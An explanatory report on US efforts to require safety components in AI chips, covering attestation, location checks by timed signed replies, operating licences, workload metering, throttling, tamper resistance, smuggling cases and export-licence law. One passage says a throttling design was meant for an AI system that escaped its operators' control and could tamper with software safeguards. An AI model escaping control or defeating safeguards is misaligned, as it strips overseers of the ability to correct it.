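# Whether Governments Can Require Safety Components in AI Chips

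## What a safety component is and why governments want one

An AI chip is a processor designed for training or running AI models in data centres. The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, and American firms control most advanced chip design. Governments have for decades required the makers of cars, televisions and telephones to build particular parts into their products, and some officials and legislators now want to require safety components in AI chips. A safety component is any hardware, firmware or software feature built into a device to resist, reveal or prevent dangerous or forbidden use. In an AI chip, it might confirm which country the chip is in, report how heavily someone is using it, or stop it from running without a valid permission.

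A government might require hardware makers to include a safety component on national security grounds or under an ordinary safety law. The US government can already do this for chips that leave the country. US law gives the Commerce Department broad authority to allow or block exports of advanced chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, and because the department can refuse a shipment, it can also set conditions for approving one. In early December 2026 Congress was close to going further. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both houses had cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The act would make checks on exported chips compulsory. The government's authority over chips sold and used inside the United States is less certain,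 because it would have to stretch statutes written for other purposes or pass a new one. Legally requiring a maker to install a component is also easier than ensuring that the component resists an owner who wants to defeat it.

### Who could be bound

Several companies handle an AI chip between its design and its use. Nvidia designs its chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures and packages most of them, and a chip may make more than one trip for testing before it reaches a customer, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains. A server builder such as Super Micro mounts the chips in computers, an exporter or distributor ships the computers, and a data-centre operator runs them, often renting the capacity to others.

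American rules already reach most of these companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Department's export controls on commercial goods. In November 2026 it issued a rule requiring data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to look into who owns or controls their customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

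Proposals for safety components aim mostly at the designer. The designer decides which circuits go into the silicon and holds the digital keys that anyone else would need to write low-level software the chip will accept. A factory makes what the design specifies. A server builder could attach a tracker to the case, but a smuggler can take the chips out. There are also very few designers and a great many buyers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, telling a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips go astray "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Huang meant this as a defence of the company, but it is also a fair argument for putting the check inside the chip, since the chip is the one thing that all of those customers have to handle.

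### Firmware, keys and attestation

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, and the maker can usually update it after sale. This matters to legislators because a requirement that new firmware is enough to meet can apply to existing designs and perhaps to chips already in use, while one that needs new circuits must wait for the next generation of hardware.

Modern chips have a small, isolated area where the maker stores a secret key that software running elsewhere on the chip cannot read. The chip uses this key for attestation, which means sending a signed message that proves its identity and the software it runs. Typically, a verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs that number together with a digital fingerprint of its firmware, and the verifier checks the signature against the maker's records. Another device cannot pass this check by replaying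 an old reply, because the number changes each time, or by copying the chip's serial number, because it would still lack the key.

Much of this technology is already in everyday commercial use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the report that did most to launch the subject, from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives several examples. iPhones use such features to block unauthorised applications, Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many online games use them to stop cheating. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie, a compute-security expert at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key.

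Two kinds of component, location verification and operating licences, build on attestation. Location verification checks where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. An operating licence is a digital permission that a chip must hold and renew to run. The CNAS design would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating if its firmware was out of date or if a required licence had lapsed.

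### Whom a component serves

Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, protects the device's owner. A catalytic converter does little for the driver but reduces the pollution other people breathe. The Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency, had a back door that let officials read private data, so it served government policy at the user's expense. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) presents the Secure Enclave and the Clipper chip as the good and bad ends of the same design space.

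But the same circuits can serve more than one of these purposes. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, two people with direct knowledge of its operations told Reuters. The same tracking would enforce export policy if the Commerce Department required it of a reseller in Malaysia.

The owner's attitude toward the component differs between the two cases, so the engineering has to differ too. Google has no reason to tamper with a component that guards its own property, but a smuggler does, and has the chip in hand for as long as the job takes. CNAS concedes that firms do not typically build commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The presence of these features in phones and game consoles is therefore weaker evidence that they would work for export control than it first appears.

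### Four degrees of force

A government's strongest option is to ban the sale of any chip that lacks the component. The ban covers both domestic and foreign buyers, and a maker that refuses to include the component has to leave the market.

A condition on export is milder, since the maker can still sell chips without the component at home. Governments can also present it as a reward. In October 2023 BIS invited proposals for "hardware-based technical solutions" that would limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities, and it suggested that chips with these features could be exempt from some of the controls. CNAS recommended a similar bargain, in which the government would promise chip firms continued access to certain foreign markets if they installed a defined set of security features.

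Governments also buy chips and fund chipmakers. They can buy only chips with the safety component for their own data centres, or make the component a condition of a grant. A maker can refuse and give up the money, so the pressure to comply depends on how much the government is offering.

The threat of regulation can also produce a "voluntary" change. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang was due in the Senate, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies which chips they have and where they are (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). No law required this. Earlier that year the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster,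 a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). This is one interested legislator's recollection, and he says Nvidia never put it in writing, but the November announcement makes it easy to believe. A change made under threat can come quickly, but the company still writes the terms (here, "some" providers) and can loosen them once the hearings are over.

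### Smuggling

The national-security concern that legislators press hardest is diversion, the movement of an exported chip to an unauthorised place or user. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but enforcement depends heavily on paperwork. Exporters check each buyer against an official blacklist. CNAS pointed out in its December 2024 paper that anyone can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre, let inspectors see them, and then shipped them to China.

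The largest criminal case so far began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing advanced chips to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their final user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and, later, Commerce Department inspectors. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number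 stickers. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) identified the manufacturer as Super Micro, which prosecutors did not charge and which said the conduct broke its policies. These are allegations in an indictment, but they show why attestation appeals to enforcement officials: a replica with a genuine sticker may fool a human inspector, but it lacks the key needed to sign a message. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after the indictment.

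The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, cites reporting in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers in June, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department has since taken over the investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* noted that the two departments' joint statement in November 2026 announced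 no charges against Megaspeed. Police in Singapore had found no offence there, though inquiries continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still looking.

Estimates of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China vary widely. Epoch AI's median estimate through the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first starts from known allegations, discounts them for error, and scales them up, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. It gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each seems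 to handle, and gives a median of 700,000. The similarity of the results is reassuring, but the first method's detection rate comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Other work supports this. In a separate analysis listed under *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimates that the smuggled hardware totals more than 1.5 gigawatts, which could mean as many as 1.5 million GPUs. SemiAnalysis has not published the chip count behind that figure.

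Nvidia's account has changed over the same period. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'There's no evidence of any AI chip*, 2025). By October 2026 the company's position was that the diversion that authorities and journalists had found was negligible compared with China's existing computing capacity (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). In the Senate in December, Huang said "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

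This evidence shows that smuggling happens, but not whether Nvidia is right to call it "negligible". Epoch AI's tally of public allegations comes to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which is plainly not negligible. But about nine-tenths of the tally comes from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, and it counts all $2.5 billion of servers in the first and every missing GPU in the second. If it counted only the $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors tied to particular weeks and left out Megaspeed, something like 60,000 H100-equivalents would remain, around 5 per cent of China's legitimate supply. Nvidia could just about defend "negligible" on that figure, but only by setting aside the prosecutors' claim that most of the servers ended up in China and assuming that almost all smugglers get caught,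 which would be unusual.

A location check would also miss Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, because the chips stay where their export papers list them. American rules generally permitted such rentals until BIS moved to restrict them in November 2026. To detect the practice through hardware, a government would need a component that reports how a chip is used.

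### Misuse and international agreements

The CNAS researchers' wider concern was how chips are used. They worried that powerful AI could be used for mass surveillance, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons. They described components that would restrict what a chip can do. One would limit how many chips could communicate with each other at high speed, so that a buyer could not join thousands of them into a single cluster to train a leading model. Another would meter a chip's work and slow the chip or shut it off when the licensed amount ran out.

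Fear of misuse applies to domestic chips as well as exported ones, because a model that helps someone design a pathogen is just as dangerous if it was trained in Texas. That fear can therefore support a mandate on every chip sold, whereas smuggling supports only a condition on exports. Preventing misuse also demands much more of the hardware and the buyer. CNAS observes that the amount of hardware needed to reach a given dangerous capability keeps falling as chips and algorithms improve. Any fixed limit would become outdated, so CNAS wanted limits that the exporter could update. But an adjustable limit gives someone other than the owner control over the chip after the sale. Critics call the extreme form of this a kill switch, a feature that lets an outsider disable the device remotely. CNAS replies that the alternative may be worse, since policing dangerous uses of AI without help from the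 hardware could require intrusive surveillance of users.

The third reason is to check compliance with international agreements. If governments agreed to limit or report very large training runs, each would want proof that the others were complying. Chips could supply signed reports of how much computing a run had used, or which data went into it. The reports would come from a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that protects its contents from tampering and inspection, so a developer could prove compliance without handing over code or data. CNAS thought this could allow agreements that slower, inspection-based bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency could not support. This is the most speculative of the three reasons, because it requires both an agreement and a rival government willing to trust a component inside an American chip. Transformer reported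 in September 2025 that the mere prospect of tracking legislation appeared to have increased Chinese officials' doubts about the security of Nvidia's products.

### From research papers to the AI Action Plan

The proposal took about two years to get from think tanks to the White House. In late 2023, a CNAS study concluded that chip smuggling was still fairly small in scale but would probably grow, and BIS requested hardware ideas at about the same time. *Secure, Governable Chips* followed in January 2024. It recommended an executive order creating a working group, led by the government's standards institute, to get governance features into every export-controlled data-centre chip. It added that governments need not use the features immediately, but that installing them early would allow a quick response if AI became more dangerous.

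By December 2024, CNAS thought firms could implement country-level location verification immediately, but it warned that rushing components into chips without research and testing might force hard choices between security and usability. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the White House told the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute".

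Exploring a safety component falls well short of requiring one, and the idea had also narrowed considerably. The 2024 researchers had imagined a general platform for licences, usage reports and treaty verification, with export enforcement as its most promising early use. The version that reached the White House would only detect whether a chip is in the wrong country. It needs the least from the hardware and reveals the least about the customer, which probably explains why it got there first. The broader version is still being pursued, and Foster has announced a bill for 2027 under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate.

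## How the components work and how soon they could be built

Location verification is the closest to becoming law of the safety components under discussion, and the easiest to build, but the usual ways of locating a device are poorly suited to it. A GPS receiver can find its own position to within a few metres, but the verifier has to trust what it reports. Satellite signals are also unreliable inside data centres, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts the cost of faking them at as little as $200. A chip could instead report which phone masts or wifi routers are in range, which would place it within 50 to 500 metres in a city. However, it would need an antenna, and people have long manipulated such reports. IAPS prefers timing how long a chip takes to reply to a message. This is far less precise, with an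 error of 10 to 1,000 km, but it is harder to fake and probably needs no new hardware.

### Timing a signed reply

A server runs the attestation exchange described earlier, sending a random number that the chip signs and returns, and measures the round-trip time, t. Nothing travels faster than light, so the distance d between server and chip has an upper limit:

d ≤ c·t/2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The message has to travel out and back, so each millisecond allows at most 150 km of distance.

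Suppose a company says that its chips are in Singapore, and a server there receives a signed reply from one of them after 4 milliseconds. The chip is no more than 600 km away, so it could be in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, but not in China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply, even if the signal travelled in a straight line at the speed of light in a vacuum. Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, which raises the minimum to 26 milliseconds. Internet researchers often assume an effective speed of only four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 39 milliseconds.

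A smuggler in Shenzhen can delay the chip's reply, which widens the circle in which the chip might be, but cannot send it early, because the chip cannot sign the server's number before receiving it. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is close to the server, while a slow one is inconclusive, since it might come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected building in Singapore. This is good enough for export control, because the regulator mainly wants to know that the chip is somewhere it is allowed to be. An honest owner who fails the test can improve the connection and try again, which would not help a smuggler.

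The margin for delay is smaller near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out that the chip was in China. Each millisecond the chip spends signing its reply adds 150 km to the distance the server cannot rule out. A verifier could get a tighter estimate by assuming ordinary internet speeds instead of the speed of light, but a determined owner can beat those speeds. IAPS gives the example of dark fibre, a cable that carries no other traffic. Messages sent over it avoid the usual congestion and arrive sooner than the verifier expects, which makes the chip look closer than it is. The c·t/2 limit still holds with dark fibre, because light travels more slowly in glass than in a vacuum.

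Using several servers narrows the chip's possible location to the area where all their circles overlap. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, gives a 50-mile radius. Accuracy of 20 to 50 miles is usually enough to identify the country, but not to reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia.

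The timing check also depends on the key staying inside the chip, because a fast reply proves only that something holding the key is near the server. If the key leaves the chip, a computer in Singapore can answer for a chip in Shenzhen, which will then appear to be in Singapore. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an owner with physical access could potentially extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware, which are much harder to copy than a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

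### What location checks cost and what they miss

Transformer reported in September 2025 that the method had worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia later privately demonstrated its own version, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, now covers more than 100,000 GPUs (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

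IAPS thinks software alone would be enough for location verification. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes it as a firmware update, since the chips already have the hardware to communicate. Either way, the maker would not have to redesign the chip. Older chips may get a weaker version, though. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence runs on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers cryptographic attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

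IAPS estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That looks low for a service that has to query chips on several continents, but even ten times that amount would be less than half a per cent of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) lists delay-based checks among the methods that government and industry could put in place in about a year.

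Governments could instead send inspectors. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of three CSET researchers who compared physical inspections with timed pings. The researchers first assessed whether five types of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and network-based methods as well as timed pings. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria, and every other method fell short on security. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much these two methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would probably find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

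The result is not very surprising, because each inspection requires travel and staff time, while a server can ping a hundred thousand chips for little more than the cost of pinging a thousand. Running so many scenarios makes the finding less vulnerable to a bad estimate of any one number, but it helps less if smugglers learn to defeat the ping itself. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations.

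A chip can respond to a ping only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar points out that delay-based checks therefore reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler might repack them. Inspectors can open crates, so CSET favours adding a small number of physical inspections to a ping system. The pings would help BIS choose which customers to inspect, for example if 2,000 of one customer's chips stopped responding in the same week. IAPS would add a central registry listing who bought each chip and where it should be, which would make large-scale cheating harder to hide.

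Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which systems regularly check that their neighbours are still present. This shows whether the machines are still together without revealing where they are, so it intrudes less on customers than measuring location does. It would catch someone who removed a few servers from a large installation. It would do less against a smuggler who ships an entire cluster, and the largest known cases involve whole consignments of servers.

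Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* rejects location tracking altogether, for two reasons. It argues that nobody can feasibly track chips in real time at scale, which is hard to defend now that Nvidia's own tool covers at least 100,000 GPUs. It also argues that a chip's location does not reveal whose work the chip is doing, which is a sound objection and the same as the rental problem discussed earlier.

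### Operating licences

A location check gives investigators a lead but doesn't disable the chip, so a smuggler who keeps a diverted cluster off the internet can go on using it. A chip that needed an operating licence, by contrast, would stop working when the licence ran out.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the idea offline licensing. The owner can deliver the licence as a file, so the chip does not need a connection to the issuer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one version, designed by James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute. Small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls circuitry that the chip needs to work. A block generates a random number, and the issuer signs a licence for that number and a set amount of computing. The block checks the signature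 against the issuer's public key, which the maker has fixed permanently in the silicon. If the signature is valid, the block adds the new allowance to its balance, then subtracts from it as the chip works. When the balance reaches zero, the block disables the circuitry it controls.

The extra circuits would add less than half a per cent to the transistor count of an H100, which has 80 billion. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million. The design also has a security advantage over a location check, because each block holds only a public key, which is of no use to a thief who reads it. To run the chip without a licence, the owner would have to alter the circuits in thousands of places. But the blocks are spread across the chip's surface with no sealed barrier around them, which Ansari points out is a weakness.

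Such a system would also make the issuer's private key extremely valuable. Anyone who stole it could license every smuggled chip of that design, and if the issuer lost it, honest customers' chips would stop working when their last allowance ran out. Licences that expire on a given date also require a clock that the chip's owner cannot set back and that has power even when the chip is in a box. The chip also needs a counter that only moves forward, or the owner could restore an earlier balance and reuse it. O'Gara and colleagues list clocks, counters and secure power sources among the parts that engineers would have to provide.

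Petrie and others have also proposed putting the controls in a second processor, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip. All the chip's instructions and data would pass through this second processor. One sealed enclosure is easier to defend than 10,000 exposed blocks, but a single successful attack would remove all the protection. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the second processor would slow the chip down.

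A cheaper option would adapt counters already in the H100, which record the operations it has performed, the data it has moved and the power it has drawn. Engineers could add logic that stops the chip when it reaches a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a hostile owner, because the counters exist for debugging and the owner can reach them through firmware. It might be adequate for a domestic cloud company with a reputation to lose, but it would do little against the smuggler who emptied the Malaysian data centre.

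A regulator could also link the licence to a location check, so that a chip could renew its licence only after it passed the check. IAPS compares this to printer cartridges, which often don't work in a printer from another region. A damaged undersea cable could slow replies from every chip in a country, and a strict system would then shut down honest and dishonest owners alike. IAPS suggests a milder response, in which the chip would lose some capability, such as fast communication with other chips, until its owner explained the problem.

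### Reports on workloads

To catch the overseas rentals that location checks miss, a regulator needs to know who is using the chips and for what purpose.

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw, because they need this data for billing and maintenance. Ansari, who rates 20 hardware mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative", puts these records in the first group. In published tests, software used such data to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But the users in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tried the software on a customer who disguises the work. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads a job across several providers. A 5 per cent error rate is acceptable for deciding whom to question, but far too high for shutting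 off anyone's chips automatically.

Electricity meters reveal even less about what chips are computing. The open language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation on similar hardware could produce similar meter readings.

These methods all rely on the data centre's operator being honest. A meter inside the chip could instead count operations and sign the total, so that a regulator would not have to take the operator's word for it. This would still not be enough on its own, because large training runs are spread across many chips. A US rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training, so 30,000 of them would take a little over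 three months to reach the threshold. Each chip's total would look unremarkable, so the regulator would also need to know which chips had worked on the same model. A developer could hide a large project by dividing it among several clouds.

O'Gara and colleagues therefore want chips to verify their connections as well. If chips encrypted the traffic between them, each would have to identify the others before exchanging data, and a verifier could learn which had worked together. The same feature could limit the number of chips in a cluster. It would also make models harder to steal, which gives owners their own reason to want it. But a developer's training methods are trade secrets, and a report detailed enough to satisfy a regulator may also help a competitor. CNAS envisioned reports that prove compliance without exposing code or data, but O'Gara and colleagues still treat these as a research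 question.

Billing records and classifiers need only software. Nvidia's monitoring tool already collects utilisation, memory and power data from customers who install it, as Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. A meter that can resist tampering by the chip's owner needs new chip hardware. Ansari classes on-chip metering as still requiring research and development, citing other researchers who found no working prototypes.

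### Throttling

A regulator might prefer to slow a chip rather than stop it. GPUs can already lower their clock speed to save power, so a crude throttle might need only firmware. But a slower clock affects every program on the chip, including harmless ones.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) describes a more selective design, which targets the chip's memory system, in particular its L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all parts of the chip share. A language model first reads the user's prompt and then writes its answer piece by piece. Reading reuses a lot of data, so shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size cut reading speed by 80 per cent but hardly affected writing. Writing spends much of its time waiting for data, so making the cache take eight times as long to respond cut writing speed by 80 per cent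 but hardly affected reading. Slowing both stages would require both controls.

The design adds fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), a trivial number for a modern GPU. The chip settles at its new speed after 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second. These figures come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, and nobody has built the circuits into a chip. The tests covered running trained models but not training them.

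Ma and Forzani wanted a way to slow an AI system that had escaped its operators' control and could tamper with any software safeguard, so they placed the controls where no program could reach them. The same circuits could also serve export policy, though they weren't designed to stop smugglers. An 80 per cent cut would reduce a cluster of 2,400 smuggled chips to the equivalent of 480, which might be enough to ruin the smuggler's business. But something has to trigger the slowdown. In a smuggled chip this would probably be a lapsed licence, since the owner is unlikely to pass on an order from outside. A throttle used this way is therefore a milder penalty for a lapsed licence, and it has all the weaknesses of the licence itself.

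### Owners with physical access

Two kinds of packaging could protect these components from an owner with physical access to the chip. Tamper-resistant packaging is meant to keep the owner out, for instance with an enclosure that erases the chip's keys when someone opens it. Tamper-evident packaging can be opened, but opening it leaves a mark that an inspector can see.

Neither is simple to apply to an AI chip. A data-centre GPU gives off hundreds of watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out, and technicians need to replace faulty parts without accidentally destroying expensive hardware. O'Gara and colleagues call strong protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments, an open problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software and firmware checks are less robust than tamper-proof hardware,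 which needs significant further research.

Ansari argues that perfect protection is the wrong goal. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras to detect whether someone has opened a nuclear store, rather than trying to make opening it physically impossible. AI chips could work on the same principle, but a seal is useful only if somebody checks it, and the replicas allegedly used in the Super Micro case suggest that relying on human inspectors is risky. An electronic seal would be better because breaking it would cause the chip to report the break in a signed message or lose its ability to sign messages.

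How much protection is enough depends on the attacker and on how many chips one attack unlocks. If every chip has its own key, extracting one key unlocks only one chip. A government laboratory might do that for a few chips it wanted to study. A smuggler would have to repeat the work thousands of times, and smuggling would become unprofitable once the cost per chip exceeded the premium Chinese buyers would pay. A flaw in firmware is much more dangerous, because every chip runs the same code and a single discovery could unlock them all. The maker can usually repair such a flaw with an update, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. Avellar argues more generally that a check can be worth having even if someone can evade it, provided that evasion makes smuggling more expensive.

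### Lead times

A one-year deadline is plausible for location checks done in software or firmware. Hardened components would take much longer. Ansari cites a January 2024 CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips*, which estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If the firms began in January 2027, the first hardened chips would appear between the middle of 2028 and the end of 2030, and they would become common between 2032 and the end of 2034. More than two years after the CNAS report, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as a subject for research.

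These dates limit what a legislature can usefully require. The Chip Security Act lets chipmakers choose the method, including physical inspections, so they could comply with existing hardware. A law that required tamper-resistant licensing within a year would amount to a ban on sales, because nobody could supply compliant chips.

Any mandate depends on chipmaking being concentrated in a few companies, and Ansari warns that this concentration may last only about as long as the development work would take. If hardened chips became common in 2034 and Chinese firms were by then making competitive chips, buyers who disliked the component could buy from those firms instead.

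## Export licences as a way to require components

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the US government the power to set conditions on exported AI chips. The act lets the executive branch restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does through the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations set out which goods need a licence to leave the country. They don't order manufacturers to build anything, but a manufacturer that wants a licence has to offer goods that BIS is willing to approve for export.

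### How a licence works

An exporter starts by looking up its product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a short code and a technical description. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs come under 3A090, and servers containing them under 4A090. *The Commerce Control List* on eCFR, the government's online text, classifies goods that are subject to the regulations but not listed as EAR99. These goods usually need no licence.

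The descriptions rely on measurable properties. The main one for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

If the product and its destination together require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS and names the buyer, the final user and the intended use. Some shipments, such as small quantities, may qualify for a licence exception, which lets the exporter ship without applying. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, then refuses the application or approves it, with or without conditions. A condition might limit who can use the goods or require the exporter to report regularly. Breaking a condition violates the regulations,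 and a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison. US law keeps most licence applications confidential, so BIS could make a location check a condition of one company's licence without the public knowing. Courts have little power to review the decision.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by informing it. eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of certain cameras* gives typical wording. BIS may tell an exporter that it needs a licence for specified users because there is "an unacceptable risk of diversion". If an official gives this notice orally, BIS must confirm it in writing within two working days. Lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters, and BIS can issue them quickly. In August 2022 it used one to stop Nvidia from shipping its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, about six weeks before it published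 a general rule.

Many of the chips made in Taiwan never pass through the United States, but BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made chip falls under American control if the chip itself, or the major equipment in the factory it comes from, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers nearly all advanced AI chips. In January 2025 BIS (2025) extended this rule to chips going anywhere in the world, and it kept that extension when it rewrote its AI chip controls in November 2026. A chip covered by the rule stays under control after a foreign company builds it into a server.

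### How refusals shape products

Because the control list uses measurable properties, a chipmaker can design a product to fall below the threshold. Nvidia has done this twice for China. The October 2022 controls covered powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia sold the A800, a version of the A100 that ran its connections at 400. A year later BIS dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the A800 under control, and Nvidia produced the much weaker H20. Nvidia designed both chips because the controls made its stronger ones very hard to sell in China, not because BIS ordered it to.

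In both cases Nvidia removed a capability, whereas a maker has to add a safety component. Older export rules include a few examples of makers having to add something.

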